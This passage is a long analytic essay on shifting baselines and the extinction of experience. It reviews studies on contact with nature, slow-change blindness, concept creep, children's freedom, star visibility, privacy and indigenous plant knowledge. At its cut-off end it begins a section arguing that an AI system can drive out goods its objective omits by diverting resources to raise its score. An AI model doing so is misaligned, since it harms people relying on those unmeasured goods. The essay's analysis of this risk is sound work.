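The evidence that contact with nature leads to knowledge of it is weaker than Soga and Gaston's review suggests. They cite a study of Akha villagers in south-west China as a sign that the loss of local birds eroded knowledge "especially among the younger generations". But villagers over 40 did no better than younger ones at naming the vanished birds, so the study is consistent with people losing knowledge through lack of contact, but not with a difference between generations.

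Most of the evidence in the table is correlational. If the cycle is real, attachment to nature and contact with it should each increase the other, so the two should be correlated. But a correlation cannot show how much of the effect runs in each direction, and it could also arise without a cycle, for example because parents who love nature both take their children outdoors and pass on their enthusiasm. However, Soga and Gaston mention research in which a few days outdoors had long-lasting effects on people's attachment to nature and their willingness to protect it. This is more encouraging than Kahn's view, because it suggests that people can regain some of what they missed.

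The link from weak public concern back to fewer natural places is the least tested part of the cycle. Soga and Gaston say only that this feedback is likely. To confirm it, researchers would need to show that places where people lost interest in nature later lost more natural areas than otherwise similar places did. Housing demand, land prices and planning law also affect how much green space a city keeps, and they can change even when public concern for nature does not.

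Even if every link is real, the cycle may be weak. Suppose something reduces contact with nature by 10 per cent, and the effect passes from contact to attachment, then to public demand, then to the number of natural places, and back to contact. If each of these four links passes on half of the change it receives, one trip around the cycle returns one-sixteenth of the original loss, and repeated trips bring the total loss to 10 / (1 − 1/16), or about 10.7 per cent. If each link passes on 80 per cent, the total is about 17 per cent. Contact would keep falling without limit only if a full trip returned at least as much loss as it started with. Nobody can tell from the correlations in the table how close the real cycle comes to this.

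The strength of these links matters in practice because conservationists now expect much from repairing them. Soga and Gaston (2026), in *Reconnecting People to Nature Across Society to Shape the Future of Biodiversity*, tie the future of wildlife to renewed contact between people and nature. If the links are weak, a city could get more people outdoors and still do little for its wildlife.

### Is contact with nature falling?

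Few studies have measured the extinction of experience over time, though people often write about it as an established fact. In *A global synthesis of trends in human experience of nature*, Cazalis, Loreau and Barragan-Jason (2022) screened 1,457 papers and found 18 studies that measured change over time. Eleven measured direct contact, such as visits to parks, and seven measured how often nature appears in cultural products such as books and films.

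Many of the studies of direct contact found a decline. Visits to US national parks fell by a quarter over 24 years, and fewer Americans bought hunting and fishing licences. In Japan, people reported seeing fewer kinds of plants and animals, with an especially large drop among children. In Canada, the number of outdoor skaters fell by about 84,000 per decade. People who love skating still have to stop if the ice no longer forms, so a decline in contact can come from lost opportunity without any change in orientation.

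Other results were flat or positive, and when Cazalis and colleagues combined the studies they found no significant overall trend in direct contact. For the studies with a series of measurements, they calculated the correlation between the year and the amount of contact, then averaged these correlations on a scale called Fisher's *z*. A value on this scale converts back to an ordinary correlation *r* with the formula:

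*r* = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1)

The average of −0.46 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.43, which points towards a decline. But the reported uncertainty implies a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.90 to 0.49, so the data are compatible with a steady decline, no change or even a moderate rise. They do not justify concluding that contact has held steady or that it has collapsed.

The result for books, films and other cultural products was clearer. The average correlation is about −0.55, ranging from roughly −0.75 to −0.26, so nature has become less common in the works that researchers examined. These correlations measure how consistently nature declined, not by how much. A film studio that showed less nature every year would score −1 whether the total decline was slight or nearly complete.

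In 2017, Kesebir and Kesebir counted nature-related words in English-language fiction, song lyrics and film storylines and found a significant decline since 1950. Cazalis and colleagues call this study the most comprehensive of its kind. Another study found that writers of English creative literature had mentioned fewer plants and animals, and fewer kinds of them, since the middle of the nineteenth century.

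The trend also appears in children's books and films. Natural settings and animals became less common in American children's books between 1938 and 2008, while buildings became more common. Researchers found similar changes in Australian picture books. Between 1937 and 2010, Disney and Pixar films came to show fewer natural settings and animal species.

The main weakness of all this evidence is that references to nature in novels do not measure how often people encounter it. Novelists may set more stories in cities because they and their readers live there, and a reader of such novels may still go walking every weekend. The studies also did not measure how much nature people saw on the page or screen. A family that watches wildlife documentaries every evening could be seeing more nature in the media than its grandparents did, even as song lyrics mention it less.

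The decline of nature in picture books may still affect what people remember. A city child can learn from a picture book that a stream once had otters, and if new books show fewer streams and otters, children have fewer chances to learn this. Older books remain in libraries, but they reach only children whose parents or teachers choose them.

In 2025 the psychologist Miles Richardson used a computer to simulate how people's connection with nature changed from 1800 onward as cities grew, nearby wildlife was lost, and parents passed their own connection on to their children. The simulated connection fell by about 60 per cent, closely following the decline of nature words in books.

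This figure comes from a model, not from measurements. Nobody surveyed people's connection with nature in 1800, and the questionnaires psychologists now use to measure it date only from the early 2000s. The match with books is also weaker support than it may appear, because word frequency is only an indirect sign of how people felt. The simulation is more useful for showing that city growth, vanishing wildlife and weaker transmission within families could together produce a large decline, though it cannot show that they did, because different assumptions might fit the same curve.

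### Where contact is steady or rising

Some of the best evidence against a general decline comes from Germany and the Czech Republic. A survey spanning 120 years covered 31 kinds of childhood experience with nature. Sixteen had become more common, nine less common, and six showed no clear trend. More children had seen a hedgehog, but fewer had seen a skylark. Children there also seemed to be visiting forests more often.

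These results show that a measure of children's overall contact with nature can hide the loss of a particular kind of contact. A child who has come across hedgehogs and often plays in the woods has good contact with nature, but may not know that skylarks used to sing over the fields nearby. Generational amnesia about one species can therefore occur even where overall contact is rising.

Researchers found no significant change in how much people used green spaces in Singapore, one of the most urban places in the world. A study of 280 protected areas found rising visits in Africa, Asia and Latin America, although some of these visitors may have been tourists from richer countries who had stopped going to parks at home. In the United States, the number of nature preschools and kindergartens grew from about 25 in 2012 to well over 250 within a few years, but these schools can reach only a small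 share of children.

More contact with nature isn't always good for it. Recreational fishing grew rapidly around Trinidad and harmed the local reef fish. A generation of keen anglers could know the reef well and still leave less of it for the next generation.

The studies also come mostly from North America, western Europe and Japan (61 per cent), with hardly any from the rest of Asia, Africa or Latin America. To get some idea of these regions, Cazalis and colleagues measured people's opportunities for contact instead. The share of the world's population living in towns and cities rose from 33.6 per cent in 1960 to 55.7 per cent in 2019. Between 2000 and 2020, the average distance from people's homes to the nearest area with little human impact grew by 7 per cent, to 9.7 kilometres. Of the 133 countries whose cities had a reasonable amount of forest cover in 2000, only eight had gained any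 by 2020.

Opportunities for contact with nature have therefore become scarcer in most places, and the change has been fastest where researchers have measured actual contact least. But this evidence doesn't show how much people use the nature around them. A city dweller who visits one good park daily may have more contact with nature than someone who is surrounded by farmland but seldom leaves the road. The measure of city forest also leaves out grassland and other green space without trees.

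Contact with nature through screens has almost certainly grown. In *Humans and nature* (2022), Barragan-Jason, one of the researchers behind the global review, says several studies have found that digital contact affects people's sense of connection with nature less than direct contact does. Kahn tested one digital substitute, a screen in place of a window.

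## Experiments on gradual change, substitutes and reminders

In experiments like Kahn's with the screen, researchers can choose what people see instead of relying on their past experience. They can't deplete a fishery over a century to study how people forget it, but they have tested parts of the process on volunteers, usually in a single short session.

### Missing a slow change

Change blindness is the failure to notice a change as it happens. In most laboratory tests of it, the change coincides with an interruption, such as an eye movement or a brief blank screen. *Change blindness* (Simons and Rensink, 2005) describes a test in which half of the observers failed to notice two cowboys in a photograph exchanging heads.

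A river in slow decline stays in plain view, so experiments that show a change without interrupting the view are more relevant. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed people photographs in which one object faded in or out, or changed colour, over 12 seconds. The participants knew that something was changing and had to click on it. Other groups saw the same changes happen instantly or during a quarter-second blank screen. Others guessed from a single picture what might change. The table gives the average percentage of changes that each group located.

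| Change | Instant | Gradual | Behind a blank screen | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears or disappears | 97 | 64 | 57 | 16 |
| Object changes colour | 92 | 31 | 41 | 20 |

Each figure comes from only 9 to 13 people. The gap between 64 and 57 could easily be due to chance, while the gap between 31 and 41 was barely statistically significant. Larger changes were no easier to find than smaller ones.

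In a pilot study, one participant realized that the colour changes were not catching her attention, so she began to study the picture at the start, close her eyes, and open them at the end. She was comparing two states instead of watching for a change, as a researcher does with two old surveys of a reef.

People do far worse when they don't know what kind of change to expect. In *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) showed 417 people a 20-second cartoon video in which a large central area slowly changed colour over 16 seconds, for example from yellow to orange. They told participants only that some features might change, and the video also included three quick changes. Afterwards, seven people described the slow change and another seven gave ambiguous answers. The other 96.6 per cent missed it. Fewer than 2 per cent of participants noticed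 the slow change in the team's earlier tests of such videos, described in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024).

Frey and colleagues also tested what people remembered. They covered the picture when the video ended, then showed it again with the area in a particular colour and asked whether it matched what had been there just before. When a distracting image appeared in between, people accepted the first, middle and last colours at rates that did not differ significantly, but accepted an unrelated colour less often. Frey and colleagues conclude that people had a precise memory that vanished almost at once and a lasting one too coarse to reveal the change. Memories of nature may be similarly coarse. Someone who remembers "plenty of birds" from childhood may be unable to say whether there were more then than now.

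People can fail to notice a change and still remember the earlier state. In another experiment, many people did not notice a building fading out of a photograph over 12 seconds, but realized it was missing when they saw the original picture again. Simons and Rensink warn against treating change blindness as proof that people stored nothing. An old photograph of a village pond might therefore help an elderly resident recognize a loss they would not have mentioned unprompted. For a grandchild who never saw the pond, the photograph would be new information. The experiments therefore apply mainly to people who lived through a change.

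Frey and colleagues also describe how observers did not notice when the viewpoint of a scene slowly rotated, but did notice when it jumped back to where it had started. The current view had become their standard, so the original looked like a change when it returned. People who regard returning predators as invaders may be making a similar comparison, although over decades instead of seconds.

### When a category stretches

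People can also misjudge a change because they start to apply a word to different things. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For about half the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 to 6 per cent. These students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier said were not. The other students, for whom the share stayed at 50 per cent, did not.

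The same thing happened with more complicated judgments. In one experiment, 48 students judged 800 computer-generated faces. When threatening faces became rare, the students began to see a threat in faces they had earlier judged harmless. Another 84 students played members of an ethics committee. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4 per cent, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

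Levari and colleagues estimated the effect with a statistical model of the odds that a student would answer yes. The coefficient for the shift was 12.5 for dots (95 per cent interval 8.9 to 16.1), 4.8 for faces (3.1 to 6.5) and 5.1 for research proposals (3.1 to 7.1). All three are clearly above zero, but they are not percentages of changed answers, and the tasks used different scales, so a larger coefficient does not necessarily mean a larger shift.

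This effect can keep people from realizing that they are safer if threats become rarer and they start counting milder cases. It can also hide how much they have lost if a good becomes scarcer and they start counting poorer examples. For example, if an angler calls a fish big when it is longer than two-thirds of the fish caught recently, a third of the catch will be "big" whether the average fish is 90 centimetres long or 45.

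The angler example is an extrapolation, because Levari and colleagues tested harms and coloured dots, but no scarce good. They also ran the dot experiment in reverse with 22 students. As blue dots became more common, the students stopped calling some borderline dots blue. If people respond to harms in the same way, a spreading harm could make its milder forms seem unremarkable. Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization*, reports a related effect, in which an overrepresentation of thin bodies changed what counted as a normal body weight among women.

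With 37 students, a sudden drop to 6 per cent had about the same effect as a gradual one. This shift therefore differs from change blindness, which depends on nothing drawing attention to the change.

Warnings did not prevent the shift either. Levari and colleagues told some of 39 students that blue dots would become less common, and those students still expanded what they counted as blue. In a further test with 91 students, the researchers told some to answer consistently and gave others the same instruction plus the chance of a $10 bonus for doing so. The coefficient for the shift was 22.0 with neither, 27.8 with the instruction alone and 15.3 with both. The shift in the bonus group was thus about 30 per cent smaller than in the group with neither, but still substantial.

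A person's standard can therefore shift even when they know that something has become rarer. But the students had to rely on memory alone. A card showing the borderline shade might have kept their answers steadier than a bonus did, and ethics committees' written rules could serve the same purpose.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast these results with a large body of work on visual search, in which people miss a higher proportion of targets when they are rare. They become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. A birdwatcher might therefore overlook the last few skylarks rather than mistake other birds for them. Levari's result is good evidence that standards can shift with what is common, but the direction of the shift may depend on the task.

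### A lake that froze or didn't

Some researchers have looked for ways to make slow change easier to see. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, by one such team, describes how a student in Princeton, New Jersey, talked to long-term residents and searched newspaper archives. She found that skating on the local lake had declined sharply over the past century and that people felt this as a loss. The town had no dramatic floods or fires, so the ice was one of the clearest local signs of a warming climate.

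The team then showed more than 700 people a chart of past winters in a fictional town. Some saw the average temperature of each winter, and others saw only whether the lake had frozen. Both charts had equally strong trends.

People who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more than those who saw the temperature record did. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61 per cent of the time. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen the temperatures. The team found the same pattern with data from real lakes. PreventionWeb's *How clear and simple data visualizations bring climate crisis home* gives a total of more than 2,000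 participants across the experiments.

In an experiment with about 400 people, those who saw a chart of yes-or-no data were more likely to report a sudden shift, and they agreed more closely on when it had happened. The underlying trend was gradual, so the researchers call this shift an illusion. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) recommends such charts to improve communication while remaining scientifically accurate. The charts are accurate, but part of their effect seems to come from readers seeing a sudden shift that didn't happen.

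A yes-or-no record also shows change only near its threshold. Once a lake has stopped freezing, further warming doesn't change the record, and a chart that starts after the last freeze shows no loss. The participants saw the whole history, which people with a shifted baseline lack. The experiments therefore test ways of presenting a record, not whether residents would notice the change without one.

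### The window and the screen

In *A Plasma Display Window?*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues (2008) tested a large plasma screen as a substitute for a window. The screen showed a live, high-definition view of the scene outside. According to Medical Xpress (2008), the view included a large fountain and trees. Thirty students worked at a desk facing a real window, 30 faced the screen in the same office, and 30 faced a blank wall.

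Each student went through two waiting periods and four tasks, such as proofreading and thinking of unusual uses for a tin can. A researcher gave instructions before each one, which raised the student's heart rate slightly. The team then measured how quickly the heart rate fell during the first 60 seconds, in beats per minute per minute.

Students' heart rates fell faster in front of the window than in front of the wall, but the screen did no better than the wall. Students who spent longer looking out of the window tended to recover faster, while those who spent longer looking at the screen did not. Students were as likely to look at the screen as at the window, so counting how many looked would have made the two seem equally good, but they looked at the window for longer.

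A simple ranking of window over screen overstates the evidence. A comparison of two groups of 30, with one measurement per person, has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Repeated measurements help, but the experiment could still have missed a smaller benefit from the screen.

The groups may also have differed from the start, because the researchers could not assign people to the window or the screen at random. The Center for Health Design (2015) explains that the screen was hard to install and remove, so they tested everyone in the screen group during the first five weeks and everyone in the window group during the next five. Only the real window let in daylight, although the British Psychological Society reports that students facing it recovered no faster on brighter days.

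The study's title refers to a shifting baseline, but all the participants were adults who presumably knew ordinary windows well. The implications for people who have known only screens depend on why the screen did not speed recovery. If the cause was its flat image, such people would miss the same benefit and might never realize it. The researchers thought it more likely that the students knew the view was less real. In that case, someone who had grown up with screens, and had no original to compare them with, might find the view restful.

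Kahn and colleagues fear that later generations will accept screens as a normal substitute for windows, and they may well be right. The experiment cannot show whether those generations would be worse off. Testing that would require people whose past experience of screens and windows differed widely.

### What people would pay to get something back

The best-known evidence linking baselines to what people want comes from Okinawa in southern Japan. McClenachan, Matsuura and colleagues (2018), in *Shifted Baselines Reduce Willingness to Pay for Conservation*, surveyed 422 residents online about how local coral reefs had changed over the previous ten years. Based on answers about the amount of coral and the number, variety and size of the fish, the researchers classed 67 per cent of residents as perceiving a decline in reef health.

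Residents also made a series of choices, each between three possible futures. Two included a protected area and cost 100 to 1,000 yen a month. The third was free, but fish catches, coral and marine life would decline by 15 per cent and coastal development would rise by 15 per cent. The researchers estimated that people who perceived a decline would pay $256.80 a year for a protected area with substantial benefits, compared with $102.50 for other residents.

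The estimates come from how people traded money against other features. In the model, each extra yen a month lowers an option's appeal by 0.00525 units. Having a protected area at all adds 7.624 more units of appeal for people who perceived a decline than for the others. The extra amount they would pay for it is therefore:

7.624 / 0.00525 ≈ 1,452 yen a month

At the study's rate of 120 yen to the dollar, this is about $145 a year, or nearly all of the $154 gap. The gap arose mostly because people who perceived a decline had a stronger desire for a protected area in general, rather than for the particular benefits on offer.

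The finding that one group placed a higher value on protection is more reliable than the dollar amounts or the gap between them. The highest payment in the survey was 1,000 yen a month, or about $100 a year, so $256.80 is more than two and a half times the most that residents were asked to consider. The payments were also hypothetical.

The study's title also makes a causal claim that the survey cannot support. People who love reefs may visit them more often, notice more damage and be willing to pay more, whatever their baseline. McClenachan and colleagues did not teach anyone about the past or compare individual answers with reef records. Ten years is also too short to test what people inherit from earlier generations. The researchers offer loss aversion as one explanation, the tendency to value avoiding or reversing a loss more than making an equal gain. If that is right, a person might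 pay more for the same amount of coral after learning that it used to be there.

An experiment could test this by giving randomly chosen residents old reef photographs, a history lesson or a virtual-reality dive, and giving others similar material about the present. The researchers would need to repeat the payment questions months later, because an effect that disappears within a week would do little to help a reef.

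The climate chart experiments come closer to such a test, because the researchers controlled which charts people saw. But they measured how large people thought the change was, and left whether people would act on it to future work. PreventionWeb mentions another study in which showing rising temperatures in red increased support for climate action among liberal viewers. This suggests that a reminder can affect what people want, but perhaps mainly among those already inclined to respond.

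### From seconds to generations

A colour change that takes 16 seconds is about 100 million times faster than a decline that takes 50 years. The visual memories that Frey and colleagues studied can fade within seconds, but people remember a childhood landscape for decades and can talk about it or look it up. The percentage of people who miss a slow change on a screen therefore can't be used to predict how many will miss the loss of a forest.

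Levari's result may apply better outside the laboratory, because the students' standards moved after a few hundred examples, and a fisher or a police officer may see as many in a year. Colleagues there, however, can object when someone's standards slip. The window experiment measured recovery within a minute, so it cannot show whether the benefit lasts after years at the same desk.

All these volunteers took part individually, and none had to learn about the earlier state from someone else. An experimenter could add succession to the dot task by replacing one member of a small group after every 50 dots, until nobody present had seen the original mix. Some groups could talk to each newcomer, and others could leave a card showing the original shades. The groups that talk would help to measure *t*, the weight people give to their elders' accounts in the earlier model of how baselines fall, and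 the groups that leave cards would help to measure *a*, the weight they give to records.

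## Whether goods other than nature are forgotten in the same way

If people judge what is normal by what they first knew, they should do so with streets, laws and customs as well as with fish. Few researchers have checked this, and for most goods outside nature they have at best measured the loss, without asking whether younger people know about it.

### Children's freedom to travel alone

In 1971 researchers asked English children aged 7 to 11 what their parents let them do without an adult. Mayer Hillman, one of those researchers, repeated the survey with new colleagues in 1990 and took part in another round in 2010. Both later surveys used the same schools where possible and also covered schools in Germany. *Children's independent mobility* (Shaw, Watson and colleagues, 2013) compares the results. The table gives the percentage of primary-school children who had each freedom.

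| Freedom | England 1971 | England 1990 | England 2010 | Germany 1990 | Germany 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel home from school alone | 86 | 35 | 25 | 91 | 76 |
| Cross main roads alone (children's answers) | 72 | 51 | 55 | 75 | 61 |
| Use local buses alone (children's answers) | 48 | 15 | 12 | 31 | 31 |

The samples came from five areas in each country and were not random. Children and parents also gave different answers. In 1990, 51 per cent of the English children said they could cross main roads alone, but only 22 per cent of parents said so. The 1971 researchers did not survey the children's own parents, so the figures in the first row may not be comparable. The bus figures don't have this problem because they come from children in all three years, and they also fell steeply between 1971 and 1990.

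Between 1971 and 1990, traffic in Britain nearly doubled while the number of children killed on the roads nearly halved. *One False Move*, the report on the 1990 survey, argued that the roads had not become safer, and that fewer children died because adults had taken them off the streets. Someone who looked only at deaths would have seen an improvement and missed the children's loss of freedom.

Parents seem to know that children are now allowed out alone later than they used to be. *Children's play and independent mobility in 2025* (Dodd, 2026) surveyed 1,974 parents and carers of children aged 5 to 11 across Britain. On average, they reported that children were first allowed out alone at 10.84 years old, and remembered the age in their own childhood as 9.70.

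Most of these parents were probably children in the 1980s and 1990s, during or after the steepest fall. They may therefore be comparing their children's freedom with a childhood that was already restricted, as Pauly's scientists compared fish stocks with ones that were already depleted. But Dodd asked the parents about their own childhoods, not their grandparents', so the answers don't show whether the parents know about the earlier loss, or what today's children know.

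A child may know that earlier generations roamed more freely and still not want to. WGBH's *Do you know where your children are* (2012) describes an eight-year-old English boy who could go no more than 300 yards from home. His mother said he preferred the family's yard to the street because the other children stayed in. He may have come to prefer the yard because his options were limited, but the preference was also sensible, since he would have had no one to play with in the street. Even if his family had remembered the old freedom perfectly, they could not have restored street play on their own.

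Some parents may not see escorting children as a loss. Traffic was the main reason English parents gave Shaw and colleagues for collecting their children from school, but some also liked the exercise, the company of other parents or the time with their child.

### The night sky

The loss of visible stars is better measured than most losses. In *Citizen scientists report global rapid reductions in the visibility of stars*, Kyba, Altıntaş and colleagues (2023) analysed 51,351 observations that volunteers made between 2011 and 2022. Each volunteer chose which of eight star maps best matched the sky. Stars disappeared from view at a rate equivalent to the sky growing 9.6 per cent brighter each year.

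At that rate, the sky becomes about five times as bright over an 18-year childhood, and a place with 250 visible stars ends up with 100. About one star in twenty disappears each year, which would be easy to miss. If the same proportion disappeared during the next childhood, 40 would remain. Each generation would have lost 60 per cent of the stars it started with, but the total loss would be 84 per cent.

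Satellites recorded much slower brightening, about 2.2 per cent a year worldwide between 2012 and 2016, and a slight fall at the volunteers' locations in North America. Kyba and colleagues point out that the satellite instrument cannot detect the blue light from LED lamps and largely misses light travelling sideways from windows and signs. This is a good explanation, but the speed of the loss remains less certain than its direction. Also, most of the volunteers were in Europe and North America.

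The volunteers reported what they could see that night, not what they remembered or thought normal, so the study does not measure forgetting. Someone could test for forgetting by showing people of different ages the same eight maps and asking which one showed the sky over their town in 1970.

People can recover a dark night sky more easily than a vanished fish. The stars are still there, and anyone who travels far enough from a city can see them. Kyba and colleagues add that the methods for reducing light pollution are well understood and often save electricity, though few places have adopted them. Some people who have seen a dark sky may still prefer a well-lit street.

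### Privacy

The claim that the baseline for privacy has shifted rests on argument alone. In their 2024 essay *How Online Privacy Is Like Fishing*, published on Schneier on Security, Raghavan and Schneier begin with Microsoft's announcement that it had caught state-backed hackers using its AI tools. Microsoft could have known this only by monitoring its users. Some people objected to calling this spying, on the grounds that everyone expects such companies to monitor what happens on their systems. Raghavan and Schneier see this objection as a sign that expectations of privacy have fallen.

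Their argument closely follows Pauly's. Software used to run on a person's own computer without sending data to its maker, whereas most apps now send a company information about their use. Each generation gets used to the privacy it knew when young, and security professionals treat as normal what was common when they started their careers.

They also point out that the law could make the loss worse. The US Supreme Court has long tied the right to privacy to whether a person has a reasonable expectation of it. If people come to expect less privacy, the law may protect less, and the next generation may grow up expecting less still.

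The essay cites no survey showing that younger people expect less privacy or know less about what earlier generations had. A columnist in The Tech (2010), MIT's student newspaper, had already made much the same claim about their own generation, also without data. People who accept monitoring may know exactly what has changed and see no practical way to refuse. To separate ignorance from resignation, a researcher could ask people of different ages what a company could have learned about its customers in 1990, and then how much they think it should be able to learn now.

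Raghavan and Schneier recommend working out what a healthy system would look like instead of comparing this decade with the last. They say that fisheries scientists now do this, but this is an overstatement, since Alleway and colleagues found that researchers had still not widely adopted historical information. The advice could still be good, because people who can say what privacy is for do not need to remember a time when they had more of it.

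### Plant knowledge in threatened languages

Losing knowledge is nearly the same as forgetting it, because a remedy that nobody remembers or has written down is gone. The remaining question is whether young people know that there was something to learn.

Cámara-Leret and Bascompte (2021) examined 12,495 medicinal uses of plants associated with 236 indigenous languages in North America, north-west Amazonia and New Guinea (described in the University of Zurich's *Language Extinction Triggers Loss of Unique Medicinal Knowledge*). More than 75 per cent of the uses were known in only one language. Over 86 per cent of this unique knowledge in North America and Amazonia was found in threatened languages, as was 31 per cent in New Guinea. Fewer than 5 per cent of the plant species were threatened, so many of the plants may outlast the knowledge of how to use them.

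These figures measure what could be lost, not what people have already forgotten. A use may also appear unique because researchers never asked the neighbours about it. In *The forest of knowledge under global change*, Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte (2026) found that the literature on Amazonian plants leaves out half of the region's Indigenous groups. They estimate that the loss of threatened languages would reduce recorded knowledge by 26 per cent, but this worst case assumes that all knowledge held in a language dies with it. Their sources go back to 1504 and do not separate past uses from present ones, so people may already have abandoned some of the practices counted as at risk.

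*Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* (Kik, Adamec and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 6,190 secondary-school students who spoke 392 indigenous languages. The students rated 90.8 per cent of their parents as fluent in an indigenous language, but only 57.7 per cent rated themselves as fluent. Secondary students come disproportionately from towns and educated families. After adjusting for this, the paper estimates that 73.5 per cent of all 18- to 20-year-olds were fluent, a smaller but still substantial fall.

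The researchers also asked the students to name birds and to list up to ten plants with their traditional uses. Students who spoke their indigenous language better did better on both tasks. When students could not give an indigenous name, they used English or Tok Pisin, the country's common language. The medicinal plants they listed this way were mostly a few widespread species such as papaya, citrus and aloe vera. Some students may therefore believe they know traditional medicine when they know only a narrow and largely imported version of it.

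Kik and colleagues did not give the parents these tests, so the decline in plant knowledge is inferred from the decline in language. Part of the link between the two arises because the tests relied heavily on names.

Hoenigman and Si (2026), in *Traditional ecological knowledge and local language amid a gold rush*, tested several age groups in one community, the Awiakay of Papua New Guinea. They showed 61 people photographs of 80 kinds of plants and animals. Older people named more of them, and the children who named the fewest tended to come from the families most involved in a gold rush that began in 2020. But children everywhere know fewer names than adults, and Hoenigman and Si say they cannot yet separate the effect of the gold rush from normal learning. Their results give later researchers a baseline from early in the change, which almost none of the fishery studies had.

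### How quickly attention fades

Researchers have measured how interest in songs, films, scientific papers and athletes declines, which is related to forgetting but not the same. They use Assmann's distinction between communicative memory, which people keep up by talking, and cultural memory, which they keep in texts, monuments and ceremonies. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity* (2020) describes 2019 research that combined the two in a single curve, which falls steeply at first and then more gently.

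Suppose everyone is talking about a new song. The talk soon dies down, but some of it leaves records, such as reviews and articles, which keep bringing people back to the song. In the model, attention after *t* years is:

*S*(*t*) = *N* [(*p* − *q*) exp(−(*p* + *r*)*t*) + *r* exp(−*qt*)] / (*p* + *r* − *q*)

Here *N* is the initial attention, *p* is the rate at which talk dies away, *r* is the rate at which talk turns into records, *q* is the rate at which attention to the records fades, and exp(*x*) means e raised to the power *x*.

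With the illustrative values *N* = 100, *p* = 0.3, *r* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.02, attention falls to 34 after five years and 23 after ten, but is still 10 after fifty. If talk never turned into records (*r* = 0), attention would fall to 5 after ten years and almost to zero after twenty.

"The universal decay of collective memory and attention" (2019) estimates that communicative memory lasts about 5.6 years for music and 20 to 30 years for the biographies of leading athletes. After roughly that long, records start to bring in more attention than talk does. These estimates do not contradict Assmann's eighty years, which is how long people could still pass a memory on by talking to one another.

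Some of the evidence is weaker than the neat curve suggests. For papers and patents, the researchers followed citations over time. For songs, films and athletes, they compared the attention that old and new ones received at about the same date, so they could not separate the effect of age from differences between generations. They also chose songs that had reached the American charts and athletes who had already succeeded. The results may not apply to something like a child's walk to school, which was never famous, and nobody counts how often people think about it.

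Attention to a good can also fall without knowledge of it falling. People can stop playing a song and still recognize it at once, or stop talking about a freedom and still claim it when someone tries to take it away.

### Standards that rose

The history of slavery and child labour seems to contradict the idea that people accept whatever they grow up with. In the early nineteenth century, slavery was legal in much of the Americas, and British children under ten worked in mills and mines. Later generations condemned both, and few people now would defend either.

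Part of this history fits the theory well. Someone who grows up in a country where young children go to school will be shocked by the idea of sending them down a mine. This is a lifting baseline, as when people take a recovered species for granted. Experiments by Levari and colleagues suggest that people may also judge milder wrongs more harshly once the worst have become uncommon.

Neither explanation covers the first reformers, who grew up while these practices were still normal. Frederick Douglass was born into slavery in Maryland, escaped as a young man and became one of slavery's best-known opponents. He could see free people around him and judge his own treatment by moral and religious principles, so he did not need to remember an age without slavery. The women of New Zealand had never had the right to vote in national elections before they won it in 1893, so people can evidently demand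 a good that nobody like them has ever enjoyed.

These cases show that low baselines need not keep people from asking for more. But unlike the loss of stars or plant names, slavery and child labour hurt people who could describe what was happening to them. A child who has never seen the Milky Way has no injury to report. Women without the vote could at least see that men had it, whereas nobody under a bright city sky can see the stars.

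The list of moral improvements is also a biased sample, because people draw it up using the standards they now hold. They can easily name a wrong they have learned to condemn, but not a good that everyone has forgotten. The counter-cases therefore show that standards can rise, but not whether they rise more often than they fall.

### What might keep a good in mind

Four things may help people remember or rediscover a good: a name for it, written records, organized defenders and a surviving example elsewhere. No study has tested this hypothesis on a broad set of lost goods to see which of the four predict whether later generations know about them.

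A good is easier to ask for when it has a name. In Papua New Guinea, the students who spoke their language best also knew the most about birds and plants. But people who use a plant often have more reason to learn its name, so knowing the name may result from knowing the plant as much as it supports that knowledge.

An early record can reveal a loss that a later one would mostly miss. In the English surveys, the share of children who could go home from school alone fell by 61 percentage points between 1971 and 2010. If the first survey had taken place in 1990, the recorded fall would have been only 10 points. Records also help only if people read them. Most of the students Kik and colleagues surveyed spoke a language with a Bible translation, usually its only written text, but having the translation did not improve their language skills. Only about a third of these translations were in extensive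 use.

The best evidence that organized defenders help people remember a lost good comes from the Yangtze, where publicity seems to have kept the baiji better known than the paddlefish. Goods other than nature also have defenders, who can keep an idea from being forgotten without making it widely accepted. Lenore Skenazy has campaigned for children's independence since 2008, when she wrote a column about letting a nine-year-old ride the subway alone (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The column provoked fierce attacks, and American parents who give their children such freedom can still face criminal charges.

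A surviving example shows that a good is still possible. Watson, one of the researchers behind the 2010 survey, told road.cc that Germany proved the loss of children's freedom was not an inevitable result of modern life. Tim Gill, who studies children's play, makes a similar point about comparing countries. Even in Germany, though, the share of primary-school children who could go home from school alone fell from 91 to 76 per cent in twenty years.

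Nobody has shown that hearing about Germany changes what English parents want. A researcher could randomly assign English parents to hear about the freedom German children have today, the freedom English children had in 1971, or something unrelated. Asking all the parents a few months later how much freedom a nine-year-old should have would test whether a present-day example persuades people better than a record of the past.

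## How an AI system can drive out a good its objective omits

Road deaths among British children may have fallen partly because children lost the freedom to go out alone. An AI system may similarly drive out a good that its objective omits, rather than just neglect it. If the good takes up time, money or attention that could raise the system's score, the system scores higher by diverting those resources from the good.

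### The omission theorem

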